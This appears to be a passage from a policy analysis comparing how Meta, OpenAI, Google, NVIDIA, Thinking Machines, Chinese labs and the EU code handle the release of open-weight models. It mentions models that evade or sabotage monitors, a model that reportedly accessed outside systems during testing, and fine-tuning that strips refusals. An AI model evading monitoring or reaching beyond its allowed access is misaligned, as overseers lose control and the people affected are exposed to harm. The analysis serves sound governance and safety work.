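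### Rules that only work on Meta's own servers

Other parts of the framework make sense only if Meta runs the model. When a model reaches the cybersecurity threshold, Meta will study whether it helps attackers or defenders more, consider giving defenders access first, and test the model again with system-level safeguards such as classifiers, strict rate limits, abuse monitoring, identity controls and logging. Meta says it will use the safeguards available in the planned setting, so it doesn't promise rate limits on a downloaded copy, but it names no replacement for them. Meta does publish a set of guard programs, LlamaFirewall, but like Llama Guard it is optional on a downloaded copy.

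As an example of the evidence it would accept for biology, Meta gives a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test of requests that could support work on biological weapons. When testers use any of a typical set of attacks, the model must do so at least 40% of the time. A model could therefore pass while unsafely answering up to 20 out of 100 dangerous questions without an attack, and up to 60 under attack.

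These figures may be tolerable for a hosted model, where filters and staff can still notice a user whom the model fails to refuse. Meta says that it may raise them in settings that increase the risk, but it gives no separate figures for open weights. If the set of attacks included fine-tuning, most models would probably fail even the lower figure. The modified Llama models that Dombrowski and colleagues tested refused as few as 5% of harmful requests, though those requests did not come from BioTIER. If the set contained only clever prompts, an open-weight model could pass and then lose its safeguards to fine-tuning within hours.

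Meta also names no measure for recalling, withdrawing or repairing a released model. Its incident response programme, as Meta describes it, identifies incidents and reports the critical ones. The omission matters because Meta can't switch off open weights, whereas a developer that hosts its own model can switch it off without a written commitment. Meta could partly fill the gap by promising to delete its own download pages, publish repaired weights, and arrange in advance for the large hosts to stop serving a faulty version. Private copies would remain, as Microsoft found with WizardLM-2, but these steps would reach most ordinary users of a very large model.

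The new rules on loss of control have the same difficulty. One outcome Meta wants to prevent is losing its ability to monitor an AI system while it operates, and it has in mind a model that evades or sabotages its monitors. If Meta publishes the weights, it immediately loses the ability to monitor any copy run outside the company, even if the model does nothing to evade monitoring.

### Whether Meta may publish a high-risk model at all

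Read strictly, these rules currently bar Meta from openly releasing the weights of any model it rates as high risk. Meta can deploy such a model only after validating safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. For an open release, those safeguards must withstand further training by anyone who downloads the model, and none that outsiders have tested closely has yet done so without badly damaging the model. Meta therefore has no safeguards to validate, and can only host the model, make it less capable in the dangerous area, or withhold it.

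Filtering the training data doesn't exempt a high-risk model from Meta's ban on release. If filtering works well enough that an attacker with modest resources can't teach the model what it lacks, the model should score as moderate risk after Meta's own capability training, and the ban doesn't apply. If it still scores as high risk, the filtering was insufficient.

Two other passages support the strict reading. For models at the high level, Meta promises tighter access controls over the weights to prevent theft or tampering, which is hard to reconcile with offering the weights to everyone. Meta could answer that it protects only the version without safeguards and publishes the other, but this answer is weak if a few hours of training can turn the published version into something close to the protected one. Meta also writes that a model that reaches an operational threshold needs mitigations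 "throughout the model lifecycle", and an open-weight model spends most of its life on computers Meta does not control.

The framework still leaves Meta a good deal of discretion. It requires attackers to be "realistic" for the threat scenario, so Meta could decide that a small group of unskilled people would not know how to fine-tune a model. That would be a weak argument, because such a group can download a version that somebody else has already altered. Meta may also take into account costs and other obstacles, such as the need for computing power, restricted materials or a laboratory. This is a better argument, especially in biology, where even good advice leaves a lot of difficult practical work. But if the obstacles are that effective, the model could not substantially contribute to an attack, and Meta should not have rated it high risk.

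In a general passage of the framework on weighing benefits against risks, Meta also explains that both are hard to measure and that some subjectivity is unavoidable. It does not present benefits as an exception to the rule on high-risk models, and that rule uses the words "only if".

The framework is loosest about evidence. Meta requires "defensible evidence" of reliable refusals under "typical adversarial attacks", and it chooses the attacks. Someone at Meta who wanted to publish a high-risk model could test refusals with prompts alone, report good results and claim to have followed the procedure. The passage on attackers who continue training the model seems to rule this out, but it commits Meta only to "consider" them. The strict reading fits the text better, because each of these loopholes requires Meta to read one passage in a way that makes another pointless. But Meta doesn't need any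 outside body to agree with its reading. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, or its director of alignment and risk makes the decision, and Meta can rewrite the framework, as it did fourteen months after the first version.

### Meta's case for openness and the doubts about its judgement

In 2025 Meta defended open release mainly on grounds of transparency. It argued that publishing weights lets outside experts examine a model, which should improve both the model and the methods for evaluating risk. Experience supports this argument, since much of what researchers know about how easily people can remove a model's safeguards comes from experiments on Llama.

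Mark Zuckerberg made a broader case in an August 2026 essay, accepting that releasing models has risks but arguing that letting AI companies keep them to themselves would be worse, according to CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence*. According to InfoCom's *Ο Zuckerberg προειδοποιεί κατά της συγκέντρωσης ισχύος στην εποχή της AI* (2026), he argues that open models are a counterweight to a few companies and governments holding all the power, and that if more people have strong tools, more people can find weaknesses and protect their systems. To counter biological and chemical threats, he would rather control the production and distribution of dangerous materials and speed up the development of treatments.

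The point about power is serious, and Meta's framework includes no way to weigh it. But it supports having good open models in general, and doesn't show that Meta should publish a particular model that its own tests rate as high risk. The point about dangerous materials bears more directly on that decision, because controls on those materials would lower the risk of every model, including ones that nobody can withdraw. These controls depend on governments and suppliers, however, and a developer has to decide based on the controls that already exist.

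The most damaging criticism concerns how Meta has reported on its own models. After Llama 4 came out in April 2025, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz put Meta among the companies "whose pronouncements about model capabilities are not to be trusted". *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026) quotes him and explains that he said this because Meta had tuned particular versions to do well on well-known benchmarks, reported their scores and released different versions to the public. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later conceded that the results "were fudged a little bit". Fortune (2026) also reports that Meta admitted using specialised, unreleased versions.

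Mowshowitz was writing about benchmarks, where a company gains by making its model look strong, but in a risk assessment, a company that wants to release its model gains by making it look weak. In both cases, outsiders have to trust Meta about which version it tested and how hard it tried. In partial response, Meta now keeps certain safety tests away from the teams that train its models, and it promises to publish its methods and the time and resources spent on testing. It may still redact parts of the reports to protect trade secrets.

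In his essay, Zuckerberg also announced a new check on release decisions. According to Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ*, Meta's board of directors will decide whether new models meet safety criteria that the board has approved. Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be solely responsible for how superintelligence develops. Board review is a stronger check than leaving the decision to the executive in charge of building the models, but Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect the board, so the board isn't independent of him.

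### Muse Spark stays on Meta's servers

Muse Spark, Meta's first major language model since Llama 4, was the first real test of the new framework. Meta launched it on 8 April 2026 in its own products and did not publish the weights. Wang gave safety as one reason. Mint's article *Mark Zuckerberg paid $14billion for Alexandr Wang's AI* quotes him as saying that the model "triggered some high-risk areas" early in training, "particularly around bio risk". He also argued that deploying it in Meta's own products allowed guardrails that would not exist once the weights were public. Wang, who is responsible for approving releases, was thus reasoning much as the strict reading requires. Meta also had commercial reasons. One analyst told Mint that the company needs a reliable proprietary model.

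Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that the residual risk of running Muse Spark inside Meta AI, the company's chatbot, is acceptable. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers a later version, states that without safeguards, Meta could not rule out a high level of chemical and biological risk for either model. With safeguards, Meta rated the later version's risk as moderate or lower when used as a chat interface within Meta AI.

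Meta has attributed Muse Spark's refusals to help with biological and chemical weapons to filtering of the original training data, later safety training, and guardrails around the system. Only the data filtering would remain largely intact if the weights were published. Meta could not switch off the filtering for its tests, which still did not rule out a high level of risk, so the filtering was evidently not enough.

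The report's timing shows why Meta's promise to publish "promptly" would be inadequate for open weights. According to Williams, the 158-page report came out the week before 20 April, which was several days after the launch.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July. According to the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta could not rule out a high risk level in cybersecurity either when it tested the model without safeguards. Several layers of safeguards again brought the rating down to moderate or lower. These ratings apply to models that Meta hosts, and its framework would require it to repeat the assessment before publishing the weights.

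### Muse Glimmer and the return to open weights

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives it 35 points on the company's index of general ability, against 57 for Muse Spark 1.2, then Meta's strongest hosted model. Several open-weight models already available scored about as well or slightly better, so releasing Muse Glimmer probably added little risk.

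*Muse Glimmer 30B*, the model's description on Hugging Face, covers chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Meta rates the chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower, and under the framework a model at this level needs no special safeguards against the catastrophic scenarios before wide release. This finding suits an open-weight model, as long as the rating still holds after somebody fine-tunes the model. Muse Glimmer may not count as a frontier model under Meta's definition, which covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations or likely to be at least as capable in a dangerous area as Meta's strongest model. Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, without the acceptable-use policy that it had attached to Llama.

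The harder case came two months later, on 15 October, when Meta released Muse Spark Open. This appears to be Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights Meta had promised in August to publish as well, as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model has 816 billion weights and can run on two Apple desktop computers. That weakens any argument that only well-equipped organisations could misuse it, although altering such a large model takes more computing power than running it.

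The table sets out what Meta has published about the risk of each model.

| Model | How people get it | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (April 2026) | Meta's own products | High not ruled out in chemistry and biology | Acceptable inside Meta AI |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (July 2026) | Hosted by Meta | High not ruled out in chemistry and biology, or in cybersecurity | Moderate or lower |
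| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Free download | Chemistry and biology: moderate or lower, without a separate figure | Same rating |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Free download, or through outside hosts | No level in the announcement | "Met the thresholds our framework requires for release" |

Meta wrote in the October announcement that open weights carry "their own considerations" and that it had therefore given Muse Spark Open additional safety training. It referred readers to the model's description on Hugging Face for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". People could therefore download the weights before they could read the full report, though this may still satisfy Meta's promise to update its reports promptly.

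The release is hard to reconcile with the strict reading. Muse Spark 1.1 might have been high in two areas, and version 1.2 succeeded it. Meta presumes that a model with minor modifications keeps the original's rating, and a stronger successor is unlikely to deserve a lower one without new evidence. Additional safety training is also the kind of safeguard that has done worst against people who can retrain a model.

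One possible explanation is that more thorough tests ruled out the high risk level, which earlier tests had not found but could not rule out. Meta may also have found a way to make safety training last longer than anyone has shown publicly. A less comforting possibility is that it measured refusals without letting testers retrain the model. The rules may also have changed. Meta assessed Muse Spark Open under what it now calls the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and did not explain in the announcement how this differs from the April version. The most informative result Meta could publish is the model's risk level after testers have removed its refusals and trained it in biology and hacking.

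The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, a newer version. Meta is also keeping Muse Wonder, a more advanced system, closed. In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Kitson (2026) reports that Wang said Meta generally keeps its most advanced models closed for security and performance reasons.

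In practice, Meta hosts its best model and publishes one that it has already surpassed. This has some of the advantages of a staged release, and it limits the marginal risk of each release, so long as other companies' hosted models don't lose their own safeguards. But the April framework doesn't require Meta to host a model for a minimum period or to have a stronger one before publishing it, so Meta could abandon the practice without amending the framework.

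## How other developers' frameworks treat open release

Apart from Meta, developers that publish weights have written down anything from a whole framework for open release to almost nothing. Five questions make their rules comparable:

1. Does the framework mention open release?
2. What does the developer test before it publishes weights?
3. Which safeguards does it have to put in place?
4. What happens if none of them is good enough?
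5. What can the developer do after release?

### Concordia AI and Z.ai

Tse and colleagues address open release most fully, because they wrote their framework specifically for open weights. It covers only models whose abilities in dangerous areas approach or match the best available, and it supplements Framework 2.0, a general set of rules that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2026.

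Framework 2.0 has red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that a developer needs stronger safeguards. For a model in the yellow zone, the developer relies on identity checks, limits on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model. Tse and colleagues find that none of these safeguards can be used with open weights, because the developer no longer controls how users access the model.

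They therefore recommend lower thresholds for open weights. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that 100 groups try to misuse a model, and that

successful attacks = attempts × success rate × (1 − share that safeguards stop).

If a host's safeguards stop 80% of 100 attempts, a model with a 25% success rate leads to 100 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 5 successful attacks. If the same model is open-weight and the groups remove its safeguards, it leads to 25. To keep the number to five, the developer would have to publish only models with a success rate of 5% or less. The limit would have to be lower still if publication attracted more groups.

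Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the thresholds should be. They ask developers to make an overall judgement about the setting in which people use the model, the people who might misuse it, what it can do after further training, and how well society can absorb the harm. A developer could therefore lower its threshold only slightly and still claim to follow the advice. They also note that the same model may exceed the threshold in a badly prepared society but not in a well prepared one. Published weights reach both, so a cautious developer would have to base its decision on the worse prepared society, though Tse and colleagues don't draw this conclusion.

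Their description of attackers is more useful. They distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. Ordinary users can run versions that a professional team has altered, so a developer can't ignore fine-tuning just because the attackers it is considering are unskilled, though Meta's wording might allow this.

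Before release, they want the developer to simulate tampering, give auditors full access to the weights and compare the model with what people can already use. Then the developer places the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that other people have uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned. The developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further measures. The developer can release the model in stages, give access to vetted researchers, or host it while it considers publishing the weights.
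- **Red:** The model has crossed a red line. The developer suspends or postpones the release until it has evaluated the model again.

Tse and colleagues list full publication only for the green zone, so a developer that starts with a staged release in the yellow zone should need evidence that the model has moved to green before publishing the weights. They don't specify what evidence would be enough.

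Under the framework, if a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, mitigation has to shift to "ecosystem-level responses" because nobody can reverse the release. In practice, the developer can warn people, and then distribution sites, hosts and the companies that use the model have to act. The framework offers the developer least in this situation, which could easily arise because people keep finding better ways to use a model long after its release.

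Two of the framework's choices are questionable. It recommends the most intensive testing for models that exceed the best hosted ones and only light measures for models well below them, but a model well behind the best hosted one can still be the most dangerous that anyone can download. It also leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse. The evidence may well be lacking, but a host can at least switch off a model that is misbehaving on its servers.

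Z.ai publishes weights itself, so it would bear the burden of these rules. However, they are recommendations, and Z.ai had already published GLM-5.3 when the framework came out. Tse and colleagues cite that release as a good example of staging, although Z.ai published no safety results that would let outsiders place the model in a zone.

### OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI wrote the rules mainly for hosted models, but mentions open release twice. Publishing the weights of an existing model requires a new assessment if the old one would no longer apply. Testers must also have the same access as attackers would, including the ability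 to fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to publish its weights.

OpenAI describes three ways to keep malicious users from causing severe harm with a High model. It can make the model refuse reliably, monitor users and stop them in time, or restrict access to people it trusts. Once the weights are published, only the refusals still apply, and users can remove them. OpenAI promises to deploy a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That should rule out publishing one with the methods available today, though OpenAI never states this as a rule. If its internal Safety Advisory Group finds the safeguards insufficient, the group can recommend other conditions, such as hosting the model instead of releasing its weights, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

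For its High biological threshold, OpenAI asks how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. This baseline is useful because other companies' releases can't change it. A series of small increases in help would therefore eventually reach the threshold, even if each might pass a comparison with the latest open-weight model.

A separate clause on marginal risk weakens this protection. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. To do so, it must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition would probably stop OpenAI from publishing the weights of a High model just because a rival had done so. OpenAI would find it hard to claim that its safeguards protect more once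 anyone could download both models and remove their refusals.

OpenAI applied these rules to gpt-oss in August 2025 and explained its reasoning in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b stayed below High in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also concluded that the release wouldn't significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and it left any further protection to the companies that would build on the models.

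OpenAI also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review its fine-tuning tests. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI had told METR to suggest only changes it could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain, which ruled out slower tests such as a long laboratory trial. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. This is still more outside scrutiny than most open-weight models get before release.

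OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides little protection once a model's weights are public. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds evidence that they aren't working, but a review can't change copies that other people have already downloaded. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, considers misuse relatively low-stakes for models behind an API, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, and the company can then withdraw the model. This argument fails for open weights, because the company can't withdraw them to prevent large-scale misuse.

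In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, while OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation. In August it was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The immediate reason was that a model had accessed outside systems during internal testing, so the new version may concentrate on containing models inside the company. A month later OpenAI called for international standards and said the discussions should cover both open and closed models, as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports.

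### Google and NVIDIA

Google publishes weights for its Gemma models, and NVIDIA does so for Nemotron. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares their frameworks with ten others as of December 2025, using nine elements such as thresholds and conditions for stopping deployment. Several of these elements matter a great deal for open release, though it isn't one of the nine.

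Google DeepMind's framework has all nine elements. It sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. This definition suits open weights because it is based on what the model can do before anyone adds safeguards. The first level for weapons of mass destruction measures harm against a baseline that excludes all generative AI. Like OpenAI's 2021 baseline, this baseline doesn't rise with each new release.

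Google has mostly avoided the problem by openly releasing models much weaker than Gemini, which it hosts. In the 2024 technical report on the first Gemma models, its researchers accepted that they couldn't prevent malicious fine-tuning, but they expected the release to add very little risk because larger systems were already available. Gemma 3 was better at science than earlier models, so in 2025 Google tested specifically whether it could help people make harmful substances, and reported a low risk. This approach is reasonable for weak models, but it doesn't tell outsiders which safeguards Google would accept for a Gemma model that reached a critical level.

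NVIDIA's framework has bigger gaps. METR's comparison lists it as including deployment safeguards, protection of weights against theft and conditions for stopping development, but not capability thresholds, conditions for stopping deployment, a commitment to test a model's full capability or a schedule for evaluations. For open weights, the missing conditions and tests matter most, because a developer needs to know what a modified model could do and when to withhold it. NVIDIA also bases its risk categories partly on a model's intended use, which is a poor guide to risk when anyone who downloads the weights can use them for something else. The company has a commercial reason to want more open models, because it sells the chips people run them on.

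### Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, which has 975 billion of them, on 15 July 2026. It held back the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company had released both by the end of the month, when it explained its approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*.

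The company aims to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. A release could begin with API access for a small group, expand to monitored access for everyone, and eventually reach open weights. Thinking Machines adds a stage in between, in which customers fine-tune a model that stays on its servers. Customers get much of the benefit of open weights, while the company can still watch for abuse and revoke access. It sells this service as Tinker, so its safety argument also serves its commercial interests.

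Each stage is supposed to give some group time to prepare. Selected defenders could find and fix flaws first, then fine-tune the model to build tools that detect attacks. Vetted researchers could examine its internal workings. The company stresses that the stages don't automatically end in open weights. It also says it could later publish a model it holds back today if defences improve.

Thinking Machines tested Inkling internally and gave four outside organisations access before release. Among them, FAR.AI tested for dangerous biological, chemical and cyber abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also trained both models to comply with harmful requests, because it doesn't count refusals as a durable safeguard for open weights. It found that the modified models gave no more help with dangerous tasks than existing open-weight models.

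Thinking Machines describes these fine-tuning tests as a way to bring out worst-case capabilities, but the training it describes only removed refusals. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss in biology and hacking. A real attacker could do the same with Inkling, so the company's result is a lower bound on those capabilities. Its comparison with existing open-weight models also has the weakness that OpenAI's 2021 baseline avoids. The company did consider whether Inkling would make dangerous abilities easier to reach, which a comparison of scores alone would not show.

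In its post, Thinking Machines admits that it still has to decide what evidence justifies moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, what should pause a release and how to measure whether society is ready. It promises a more detailed framework with stop conditions. Until then, the company can use its stated principle to justify either publishing or withholding almost any model. Outsiders also had little information for judging the model when it was released. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found its description much shorter than he expected from American laboratories, and the fuller account of the safety tests came about two weeks after the weights.

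### Mistral and the largest Chinese developers

METR's list of twelve developers with published frameworks does not include Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai, all of which publish strong open-weight models. Mistral and Z.ai were among the companies that promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish a framework.

When Özcan and colleagues reviewed Mistral in July 2025, it had published only a framework for screening users' requests, with no tests of dangerous capabilities. Such screening doesn't cover downloaded copies of a model. Mistral has since committed to the EU's code of practice, which requires signatories with the most capable models to write a safety framework, so it may have an unpublished one.

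DeepSeek has published more about the risks of its models than about when it would withhold one. In September 2025, eight months after R1's weights became public, its researchers described the model in a peer-reviewed article in Nature. Tse and colleagues cite such peer review as good practice. They also cite the article's warning that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still get around a model's refusals, and that fine-tuning can weaken its protections further.

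Alibaba publishes optional guard models called Qwen3Guard, similar to Meta's Llama Guard. Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026, and within a day it outranked Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular ranking of coding models, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The model may be safe to publish, but METR lists no Moonshot framework against which to check the decision.

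The Chinese government hasn't filled this gap. The day after Kimi K3's release, President Xi Jinping encouraged the industry to pursue open source but also warned about AI's rapid progress. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they mostly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights. In a broader governance framework, China's cybersecurity standards committee calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on common rules, tell users about the risks of a downloaded model and list forbidden uses, according to Tse and colleagues. These measures depend on the cooperation of the people who download the model.

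The poor results of Paskov and colleagues' count suggest that developers without a published framework often lack tests. Some may still test a model thoroughly and publish nothing, for commercial or political reasons.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code is the nearest thing to a common standard, and its chapter on safety and security covers only models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act exempts open-source developers from some of its duties, but not if their model has systemic risk. The chapter has several consequences for a signatory that publishes such a model:

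- It has to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.
- Its safeguards have to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking, with the way it releases the model taken into account. The code's examples include filtering the training data, staging access and not publishing the weights at first.
- It may go ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. If not, it has to take measures such as restricting the model, keeping it off the market or withdrawing it.
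- It has to protect the weights against theft until it publishes them. A model less capable than one that anyone can already download is exempt from this duty.
- After release, it has to keep monitoring the model, for example by following public forums and code repositories, and report serious incidents.

The code's requirement on safeguards is stricter than Meta's because it names fine-tuning as an attack to withstand. If a model is dangerous without its safeguards, a signatory that takes the code literally can't justify publishing it by relying on refusal training. But signatories define their own tiers and decide which risks are acceptable, so one company could publish a model that another would withhold, and both could claim to comply. The duty to report incidents is much weaker for open weights, because a signatory won't learn of most incidents.

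OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code, while Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, in August 2025. A developer that doesn't sign still has to obey the AI Act if it offers its model in Europe, but can show compliance in other ways. Signatories give their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only as far as these help to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its summary.

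### Four approaches and their problems

Developers have arrived at four broad ways of handling open release, and many combine them.

One approach is to release weights only if the model is below a threshold. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, and Meta's framework requires it on a strict reading. The main problem is that the developer checks the threshold on release day, but the weights remain available for years. OpenAI regards any one test as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model. Suppose better tools and training data raise the score attackers can get from the same weights by one point a month, and the threshold is 60. The model would then have to score below 36 at release to stay under the threshold for two years. Defenders can reply that a developer can build in such a margin, and that OpenAI tested gpt-oss with better training methods than most attackers have. A margin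 works if the developer chooses it before seeing the score, but none of these frameworks sets one.

Z.ai and Thinking Machines both favour staging the release. Defenders keep the fixes they make during a stage, and the developer can still cancel the open release, though neither company has published conditions for doing so. Critics can say that staging only delays attackers' access to the model, and that monitored users reveal little about how people will behave without monitoring. Security experts may also be pessimistic about the race between attackers and defenders that follows. Zhang cites early polling in which a growing number expected AI to favour attackers, at least in the short term.

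**Relying on safeguards inside the model.** Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, and OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss. Defences added after training have done poorly in outside tests, so a developer can't use one to justify publishing a model that would be dangerous without it. Both kinds of safeguard still stop casual misuse, and the effects of data filtering last much longer than those of defences added after training, which is a good reason to include both in every open release. For a model close to a threshold, only filtering could change the decision on whether to release it.

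A company that publishes no rule for open release has no promise to break, and outsiders can't tell whether it considered withholding a model. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Even a weak framework lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did. The best arguments for not publishing one are that frameworks are voluntary and companies can rewrite them, as Meta did after fourteen months, and that a developer far behind the leaders has no hard decisions to make. The second argument was plausible for most open-weight developers a few years ago, but not for Moonshot or Z.ai in 2026.

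The table gives the answers to the five questions. A dash means that the documents discussed here contain no answer.

| Framework | Mentions open release? | Tests before release | Safeguards required | If none suffices | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI and Z.ai | Yes, throughout | Simulated tampering, audits with full access, comparison with existing models | Depends on the zone; recommends filtered data and staged access | Suspend or postpone | Watch public copies and warn; others have to act |
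| OpenAI | Yes, briefly | Fine-tuning, as attackers would | For High models, enough to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Change the conditions of release, for example by hosting | Review safeguards, with no effect on copies |
| Google | — | Full capability; misuse tests for Gemma 3 | Mitigations at critical levels | Stop deployment | — |
| NVIDIA | — | — | Deployment safeguards, without capability thresholds | May stop development; no condition for stopping deployment | — |
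| Thinking Machines | Yes, throughout | Internal and outside tests, with refusals removed | No fixed list; refusals don't count as durable | Stay at a more restricted stage; stop conditions not yet written | Support for defenders |
| Meta (April 2026) | Yes | Fine-tuned versions, trained further in dangerous subjects | Enough to reduce the risk to moderate or lower | No deployment | Updated report; no recall or repair |
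| Mistral (July 2025) | — | — | Screening of requests | — | — |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba | — | — | None; Alibaba offers optional guard models | — | — |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Evaluations and simulated attacks | Must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning | Restrict, withhold or withdraw | Monitoring, incident reports, withdrawal or recall |
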